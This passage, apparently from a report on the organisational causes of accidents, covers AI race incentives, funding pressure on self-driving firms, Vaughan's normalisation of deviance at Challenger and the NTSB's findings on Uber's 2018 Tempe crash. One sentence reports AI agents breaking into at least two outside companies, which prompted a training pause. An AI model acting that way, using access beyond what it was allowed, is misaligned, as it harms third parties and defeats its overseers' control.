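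All these races depend on a prize for coming first, and the size of that prize is disputed. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy a leader's discoveries, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a leader in front. Choi and colleagues think the advantage is real, because early users supply data, strong models help to build their successors, and customers find it hard to switch. If the critics are right, companies gain less from hurrying than they think, but they will still hurry as long as they believe that coming first brings a large advantage.

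### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a race, where theorists assume they choose by calculation. Participants played in pairs. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

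The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected their general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 participants, a rival's unsafe choice in one round made participants more likely to choose unsafely in the next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

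These patterns fit the incentive view, since the situation predicted behaviour better than temperament did. But they are weak evidence, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The setback also affected only the player, so the game cannot show whether people would take the same risks with strangers' lives. Falling behind also does not necessarily lead to recklessness. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a less capable laggard uses a risky technology only if it first catches up with the leader.

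More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework able to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), had already warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

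Such statements show that well-meaning people feel the pressure, but not how strong it is. Competition is also a convenient excuse, and shared rules can suit the companies that ask for them. A company can stop on its own, as OpenAI did that summer when it paused its model training after its AI agents had broken into at least two outside companies.

### Funding rounds and exits

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, finds similar pressures in how investors finance the industry. In *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), he accepts that a company planning to run its cars for the long term has a reason to make them reasonably safe. But many companies have a shorter horizon. A company funded by venture capital may have committed to delivering a product within five years, which has proved far too little time to develop self-driving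 cars and deploy them at scale.

A company that runs out of time can raise more money only if it shows investors progress. Koopman thinks this favours milestones that display what the cars can do, above all removing the safety driver. In terms of the multitask model, removing the driver is the measurable task, because investors can see an empty front seat but not whether the company has found the rare situations in which the software fails.

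Early investors and founders often have exit plans for turning their shares into cash, which shorten their time horizon further. A founder who expects to sell in two years has little financial reason to prevent an accident after that. An exit can be a stock market flotation, a merger with a listed shell company or a sale to a competitor. According to Koopman, each route has historically rewarded apparent progress in function over safety.

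A well-informed buyer would pay less for an unsafe company, which would give the founder a reason to care about safety. But Koopman observes that money spent on an aura of safety can bring a good return. Unless a company commits to industry safety standards, outsiders may have to examine its practices and culture closely to tell whether it is actually safe.

Investor pressure can reach the person who signs the safety approval. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering will get a huge bonus if the approval is on time, and threatens to dismiss an assessor who refuses it. The chief executive cannot be expected to step in, because the board will dismiss the chief executive if a late launch delays the next funding round. All of them therefore have a reason to hope that any accident happens after the investors have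 cashed out.

Koopman deliberately made the case extreme and thinks a small part of this pressure would corrupt an assessor's independence. He also describes an assessor with a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if the company misses its deadline. Options worth $3 million would be sixty times the $50,000 bonus in the earlier example.

Koopman does not attribute all this to greed. He regards many of the industry's engineers as sincere, and says that some founders from consumer software believe that removing bugs makes a product safe. Those founders would make the same mistake even if their investors were patient, so part of Koopman's account concerns ignorance rather than incentives.

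Koopman's argument fits Waymo, whose owner could afford to wait, better than it fits Cruise. Cruise also had a rich parent, General Motors, and still lost its California permit, and a wealthy owner can be impatient. In his essays, Koopman gives reasoning and examples but does not compare companies with different kinds of funding.

### Reputation, liability and pride

The main objection to the incentive view is that it counts the rewards for speed but leaves out the incentives for safety. A company that hurts people can lose customers and have to pay damages, and most engineers would be ashamed to build something dangerous.

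Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus. In the numerical example, the safety reward of 0.6 could consist entirely of professional satisfaction. A larger delivery bonus still reduced safety effort to zero, although the employee took as much pride in safe work as before. A company that relies on its engineers' pride for safety therefore has to be careful about which other work it pays bonuses for.

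Reputation is a stronger restraint, at least for a company that expects to survive. Koopman, in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, says the self-driving industry's survival depends on safety. But he adds that a company's own survival inevitably ranks above its internal safety goals, and that penalties such as recalls may arrive only after the next funding round. Cruise lost its permit in 2023. In June of that year, its website declared that "safety is what matters most". Few companies suffer a heavier penalty than Cruise did. The prospect of that penalty did not prevent the failure, though the penalty may have made Cruise's rivals more careful.

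One company's accident can also damage public trust in the whole industry. The company responsible then bears only part of the reputational harm, just as a company racing to develop AI bears only part of the danger it creates.

Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the earlier example had $200 million in assets and no insurance, a $1 billion accident could cost it only $200 million. Its expected loss from hurrying would fall from $2 million to $400,000, and other people would bear the rest. Stricter liability and changes to pay can narrow such gaps, but neither enables a small company to pay for a large disaster.

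The incentive view is too flexible to be useful if researchers can attribute every hasty launch to bonuses and every delay to concern about reputation. They need to specify beforehand who gains, who loses and by how much. They might then predict, for example, that companies work harder to prevent accidents that would soon cost them money than to prevent violations that usually cost them nothing.

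Waymo's low injury rate and its repeated school-bus and lane-closure violations fit that prediction. But the lane-closure violations could also have a technical explanation. Cars meet ordinary traffic every minute and a closed freeway lane only occasionally, so the software may have had less chance to learn about closures. Choosing between these explanations requires cases in which the commercial pressure changed and the technology did not.

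## The culture, structure and complexity views

The incentive view explains why someone who sees a danger might run the risk anyway. It explains less when nobody with the power to stop a launch sees much danger in it. In the culture view, a group may have grown used to a warning sign. In the structure view, the warning may never have reached the person who decides. In the complexity view, the parts of a system may have interacted in a way nobody foresaw.

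### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but boosters from earlier flights had come back with eroded rings or with soot that had blown past the first ring.

The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, learned that the overnight temperature would be far lower than at any previous launch. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to close a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. That evening Thiokol held a teleconference with NASA staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and at the launch site. The Report of the Presidential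 Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident contains detailed testimony about the argument.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any flight. The evidence was mixed. The flight at 53°F had left the most soot, but one at 75°F had left some too, and when NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, but he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to introducing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later explained that a 53°F limit might have delayed the shuttle until April.

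Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present agreed to recommend launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always needed to show that a shuttle was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", but the data were too thin to do so. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

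The managers could have waited for a warmer day without any new technology, so their decision to launch easily meets the test for an organisational cause. The dispute is over why they chose to launch.

### Why Vaughan calls it a mistake

The commission gave an explanation close to the incentive view. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that NASA had waived constraints at the expense of safety.

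The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed much the same, and chose Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she changed her mind in the thirteenth month of the project, when she checked three of the supposed rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three actions had complied.

One misunderstanding concerned a "launch constraint" that NASA had placed on the boosters in 1985 because of O-ring damage. At NASA a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception. Mulloy waived the constraint before six flights in a row, and members of the commission took this to mean that he had ignored it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" written on the booster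 charts and compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other shuttle parts. In a document written before the first flight, NASA had explained the wording by saying that some risk would always remain in an experimental vehicle and that engineers had to judge before each launch whether they could accept it.

Vaughan concluded that the managers and their engineers had come to believe that damaged O-rings were safe to fly with, and that the managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. When engineers found damage after a flight, they first treated it as a possible danger. They then analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate that much, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Each decision looked reasonable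 beside the one before it, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had helped to write the earlier assessments. Eventually the booster project stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, told the commission that his office therefore received no anomaly reports about it.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had flown 24 times under its existing launch rules. But a shuttle with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight would have about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of surviving 24 flights. None of the 24 had flown with O-rings as cold as those on Challenger's final flight.

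Money and deadlines still matter in Vaughan's account, but their influence came earlier. Engineers and managers shared a profession that expects compromises between cost, schedule and safety, and this shaped what they thought worth their time. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". Vaughan also describes how the review process obscured the seriousness of the problem, though nobody intended it to. Day-long arguments at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

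There is some good evidence against the view that managers would sacrifice anything to the schedule. NASA had already postponed Challenger three times, and the booster engineers who opposed its launch had earlier got another launch delayed by two months. The commission's evidence was also lopsided, since it called the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch and none of the eight others on the teleconference. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching. But he added that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision, so silence in the room did not necessarily mean opposition.

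Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is harder to defend in full. Aldrich testified that the programme's requirements told managers to bring critical problems to his level, and nobody brought him Thiokol's objection. Mulloy replied that the matter had been resolved and no launch criterion violated. Whether he broke the rule depends on whether the problem was critical, and after years of seeing erosion accepted, he believed it was not. This supports Vaughan's view that he did not *knowingly* break a rule, but an outsider could reasonably say he broke one.

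Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because an account in which everyone conforms to a shared culture does not explain why he and Thompson resisted it.

Vaughan warned in her 1996 book that replacing NASA's staff would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same forces. Columbia broke up seven years later. Another accident in such a risky programme proves little by itself, but NASA's path to this one was strikingly similar to its path to Challenger. Foam had been striking shuttles for years. Vaughan records that a few days after the loss, the programme manager held up a large piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and discounted it as a probable cause.

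### Drift towards the limit

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, came to the subject from designing control systems for hazardous plants. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organisation can approach disaster without receiving a warning, unlike NASA, where a group received one and reinterpreted it.

Rasmussen pictures everyday work as a point moving within three limits, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, staff have more work than they will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures move the point towards the safety limit. People also keep trying small variations in how they do the job, and the ones that save time or money tend to last. Safety campaigns push the point the other way, but they have to continue because the other two pressures never stop.

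Suppose the emergency-call company shortens its 48-hour replay test by a tenth after every quarter without an accident. No single cut seems reckless, but after two years the test lasts less than 21 hours. This could happen without a bonus scheme, just because the testers are tired.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. People in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetable. Each was trying to save money in their own area, and none could see how the others had already weakened the ship's defences.

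The model also implies that investigators should not rely on broken rules to explain an accident. Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow work instructions to the letter, which is why officials can stage a strike by "working-according-to-rules". An investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule after any accident.

Rasmussen's model has no scale for measuring how close a company is to the safety limit. It also does not explain why one company drifts further than another under similar pressure. The difference may depend partly on who can see the drift and who has the power to reverse it.

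### Control, feedback and reporting lines

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A driver, a program, a safety committee and a regulator are all controllers, each trying to keep some process within safe limits. Dobbe, who applies Leveson's work to AI, lists four things that a controller needs:

- a goal, which includes the limits the process must not cross;
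- the power to act on the process;
- a way to observe the state of the process;
- an accurate model of how the process behaves.

Accidents often happen because the controller's model of the process no longer matches the process itself. The Waymo assistant who answered "no" about the school bus in Austin could have held the car back but misunderstood the situation on the road. A system can be unsafe even when each component is reliable, so Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

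Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system acted on illegitimate inputs, and that neither its design nor its safeguards took account of what a false accusation does to a family. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent people, but anyone it did accuse would still have needed a proper way to contest the decision, which is a form of feedback.

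The sociologist Andrew Hopkins considers reporting lines the most important channels for feedback. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) discusses his work on industrial disasters, which includes books on BP's Texas City refinery explosion and the Gulf of Mexico blowout, and the paper "Why safety cultures don't work". In a later book, *Organising for Safety*, Hopkins argued that an organisation's structure creates its culture. Suppose a plant's safety engineers report to the plant manager, whose own career depends on output. The manager can overrule them and also decides whether to promote them. If they report instead to a head of safety who answers to the chief executive, their warnings can bypass the manager. Managers then learn to take warnings seriously, and their attitudes change as a result. James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, took a similar position in *Managing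 the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), arguing that shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do.

The Challenger testimony partly supports Hopkins's claim. Early on launch day, Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been settled. Lucas was outside the launch approval chain and did not pass the concern on because that was "not the reporting channel". Four senior officials, including the launch director and Aldrich, testified that they never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was sure he would have stopped the launch had he known, although that is easy to believe after an accident.

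But Mulloy did have a working line to Aldrich. He used it at about 11.30 that night for a call about the ships that would recover the boosters, and nobody on the call mentioned the O-rings. A different reporting line, as Hopkins would recommend, might have let Boisjoly's warning bypass Mulloy. The existing line failed because the people at its lower end no longer regarded the problem as news, as Vaughan argues.

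### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful that good organisation would be enough to prevent accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems will have accidents however well they are run. "Normal" here means built into the system, not frequent. Such systems combine two properties.

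Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Waymo's trouble with school buses began this way, when an update to one function made a previously harmless function hazardous.

Tight coupling means that events follow one another so quickly and with so little slack that nobody can step in. In 2024, for example, a faulty update to a widely used security program crashed computers around the world before most owners knew about it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts the others. An assembly line has few surprising interactions, and a supervisor can usually stop it. Perrow considers a nuclear plant both complex and tightly coupled.

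Systems that are both complex and fast-moving create a dilemma for managers. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when a failure is unfamiliar, which favours letting them decide on the spot. But when the process moves fast, they have no time for that, which favours strict central rules. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both.

He also distrusted extra safeguards, because they add parts that can interact. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both fail once in 10,000 times. If a common cause also disables both once in 1,000 times, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. Thiokol's final case for launching Challenger relied on the second O-ring in a joint to seal if the first did not, but the cold was a common cause that affected both.

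Even so, Challenger fits Perrow's theory poorly. Engineers had worried for years about the part that failed, it failed in roughly the way they had feared, and they had hours to stop the launch.

### The reply from high-reliability research

From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which ran complex, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations pay attention to small irregularities, value maintenance as well as innovation, give people overlapping duties so that they check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find a culprit. The Berkeley group also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma. On a carrier, most decisions follow rank during routine operations, but when the pace rises,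 they pass to whoever knows most about the problem.

The practices are almost the reverse of normalised deviance. The research cannot easily show that they caused the organisations' good records, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. A lucky organisation with ordinary habits would also have qualified for study. Carriers and control centres have had decades to learn from fairly stable technology, while an AI company may replace its main product several times a year.

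Software companies do have one comparable practice. Kroll and colleagues describe "site reliability engineering", which Google developed to keep its services running. A team agrees in advance how much failure it will tolerate. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When the team has used up this "error budget", it delays new features until the service is stable again. Senior managers can often overrule the delay, but the practice is designed to make that difficult. It works well for outages, which everyone notices at once and which cost the company money, but harm to strangers is harder to count and so easier to leave out of the budget.

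Leveson takes a position between the two camps. As Kroll and colleagues explain it, an extra control can reduce risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. A control added ad hoc after an accident may instead increase risk, as Perrow feared. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it makes the system simpler as well as safer.

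### Six lessons for AI

Kroll and colleagues draw on all these traditions to list six "unlearned lessons" from earlier disasters and match each with a practice they see in AI development.

| Lesson | Earlier example | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range for Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Business pressure on the Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
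| Permanent rush | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank | Companies talk of a race and release test versions as infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying result | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters and guard models stand in for control of the whole system |
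| Kicking the can | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame for the design |

The bank shows how an organisation can suppress bad news without silencing anyone. Its risk department ran a stress test, which showed that a rise in interest rates would lower the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

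In one example of poor risk perception from health care, developers built a model to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and used each patient's past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because the United States spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

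The Chernobyl example is weaker because the control rods were flawed, so at least one component was already unsafe.

Kroll and colleagues drew their lessons from organisations that failed, but the conditions they list are also common in technology companies whose products never end in disaster. So the list is a good guide to what an investigator should look for, but it cannot show how much any one condition raises the risk. Estimating that would require comparing the failed organisations with companies that rushed just as much but had no disaster.

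### Can a company install a culture?

After reading about NASA, a chief executive might decide to spend money on improving the company's safety culture. The idea of safety culture has been popular. In *Talking about safety and culture*, Silbey counted more than 2,250 articles that used the term between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before.

Susan Silbey, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks most talk of safety culture misunderstands what culture is. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) distinguishes three ways of using the word. Some writers treat culture as an attitude that causes people to behave safely. Others treat it as something managers can engineer through the organisation's design. Silbey sides with a third group, sociologists and anthropologists who think culture both emerges from what people do together and shapes what they do next,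 so nobody can fully direct it. Kroll and colleagues report her complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed.

People who treat culture as an attitude also tend to focus on the attitudes of junior staff, who have the least power over budgets and deadlines. At the emergency-call company, a poster urging testers to speak up would not change the sales director's promise of a Monday launch.

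Appointing an official critic can become a ritual in the same way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or others saw it as a formality. They conclude that a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions.

Silbey's criticism also counts against Hopkins, since redrawing reporting lines to change attitudes is a way of engineering culture. Hopkins could reasonably reply that even if nobody can predict how a new reporting line will affect attitudes, it changes who hears a warning and who can punish the person who gives it. A company can check both within weeks.

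### How to tell the accounts apart

Suppose investigators open the emergency-call company's files after the woman's death. If the incentive view is right, they should find a manager who knew that skipping the test was dangerous and had a reason to skip it. If Vaughan is right, they should find that earlier updates had also misjudged quiet callers, and that staff discussed and accepted each one, tolerating a larger error every time. If the structural accounts are right, they should find a warning that never reached anyone senior enough to act on it, or a test that had shrunk over the years without anyone deciding to shrink it. If Perrow is right, they may find no warning, only two changes that each passed their own tests but caused harm together.

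The accounts also differ on remedies. If the company abolished the bonus and replaced the product manager, the new manager would run the test, according to the incentive view. On Vaughan's account, the new manager would inherit the old idea of an acceptable error and might skip the test without thinking this wrong. Hopkins would expect little improvement unless the testers could also take a warning to someone above the manager.

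If the company instead adds a second automatic check, Leveson would expect it to help, as long as the engineers had worked out how it would interact with the rest of the system. Perrow would expect it to create new ways to fail, and he might also expect the dispatchers to think they no longer need to reread low-ranked calls.

Perrow's and Vaughan's accounts may differ most on whether slowing down releases helps. Suppose the company releases each update in one small town for a month before sending it anywhere else. On Perrow's account, this looser coupling should prevent a good deal of harm, because a strange interaction would show up while few callers were exposed. On Vaughan's account, the month could make matters worse. If the town's dispatchers noticed a few odd scores and nobody died, the company would see the month as evidence that odd scores are normal.

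## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down towards her phone. The crash was probably the first fatal collision involving a self-driving car. The car recorded what its software did in the final seconds, and the NTSB investigated the company as well as the car. It is therefore possible to examine in unusual detail whether better engineering or different decisions would have saved Herzberg.

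### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and walking from the left towards the car's lane. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. The table uses the NTSB's published data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
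| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

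The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of that kind of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was crossing the road, but the software repeatedly discarded them as it reclassified her.

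The system also made no provision for jaywalkers. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers during tests. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to deal with them.

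With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer round Herzberg on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could reduce the harm. But Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, a feature it called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check whether the danger was real and the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The car gave Vasquez no warning when the pause began.

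After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez had looked up about a second before impact and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had lost some speed since the emergency began, mainly because its route included a right turn ahead.

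### What braking at once would have done

Suppose the car had started to brake as soon as the software recognised the emergency. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The software could not slow the car by more than 7 m/s². It also could not increase the braking by more than 5 m/s² in each second, a limit written as 5 m/s³. At that rate, full braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up, which is longer than the car had. While the braking is still building, after *t* seconds,

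speed = 19.3 − ½ × 5 × *t*²

distance = 19.3*t* − ⅙ × 5 × *t*³

The distance reaches 22.3 metres after about 1.24 seconds, when the speed is 15.5 m/s, or 35 mph.

After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how fast braking could build to 20 m/s³. Full braking then takes only 0.35 seconds, during which the car covers 6.6 metres and slows to 18.1 m/s. Over the remaining 15.7 metres,

speed² = 18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7 ≈ 108

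This gives an impact at 10.4 m/s, or 23 mph. The calculation ignores the short delay before real brakes respond.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* that a very short delay before braking is sensible but a full second is far too long. Removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Letting the braking build faster as well would have cut it by another 12 mph and reduced the energy of the impact to little more than a third. With both changes, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

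The test speed mattered too. Uber let its cars drive themselves in Tempe at up to 45 mph. It later adopted a limit of 25 mph. At that speed, a car with 1.2 seconds of warning would have 13.4 metres in which to stop, and would need only about 11 metres under the later braking limits.

At 43 mph, the software had to recognise the danger sooner. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept a record of an object's earlier positions and accounted for jaywalkers. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is believable because the car's sensors had detected her even earlier, although Uber was testing its own fix on a case it already knew. It suggests that Uber's engineers could fix the main faults in about six months.

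### The safeguards Uber removed

A company that tests unfinished software expects it to fail sometimes, so safety depends on what else can stop the car. The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritising conflicting commands.

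Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

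Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one operator. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Vasquez would have been less likely to stream a television show with a colleague beside her, although a colleague busy with a laptop might not have seen Herzberg in time. Vasquez's phone was streaming a show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it.

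Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Its rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

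Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the company instead encouraged engineers and drivers to follow its general norms, including "We have a bias for action and accountability".

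Uber took technical shortcuts, suppressing hard braking and switching off Volvo's system, that each relied on the operator to brake. But it also removed the operator's colleague and seldom checked whether the operator was watching the road. Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Nobody at Uber had the sole job of considering such decisions together.

### A smoother ride for the chief executive?

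The NTSB established what Uber had decided but only partly explained why. Press accounts, many from anonymous employees, add a motive. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit. According to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018), the Arizona team saw his planned visit as "a critical opportunity to demonstrate their progress". Uber also hoped to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December, according to Fortune (2018).

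Business Insider, citing employees and internal documents, reported that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on a ride planned for about April. Templeton (2018), commenting on that investigation in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, describes an order to make the ride smoother, with no more than one obvious mistake per demonstration. He also links Uber's removal of the second operator to a push for more test miles before the ride. Employees quoted in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* said the change let Uber log twice as many miles with each pair of drivers.

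Uber also had a safety reason to limit braking. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, former operator Ryan Kelley recalls a day in December 2017 when the car braked hard and needlessly for people on the pavement. After three hours he was too ill to continue. Sudden braking can also cause rear-end collisions. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents the NTSB counted, another vehicle had hit an Uber test car from behind, though the agency does not say how many followed a false alarm. Templeton doubts that "disabled" is the right word, because Uber may never have had emergency braking good enough to use.

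The demonstration may have mattered less than the employees thought. Khosrowshahi and other executives had already visited Pittsburgh and left impressed by the unit's progress, according to a New York Times account cited by ABC15. Khosrowshahi told staff that Business Insider's investigation did not truly reflect the unit. But he also said "We have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

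The pressure for more testing is the best supported part of this account, because Uber itself gave investigators that reason for using single operators. The evidence for the order to make the ride smoother comes from anonymous employees and unpublished documents. If that order was the main reason for suppressing hard braking, the decision is a strong example of the incentive view, but if the main reason was false alarms, the engineering view explains it better, because more accurate software would not have needed the pause. Both reasons may have contributed, since braking hard for a false alarm would also spoil a demonstration.

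### A warning five days earlier

On 13 March, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, and six other executives and lawyers. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", that operators were seldom fired after repeated infractions, and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The Information published the email that December.

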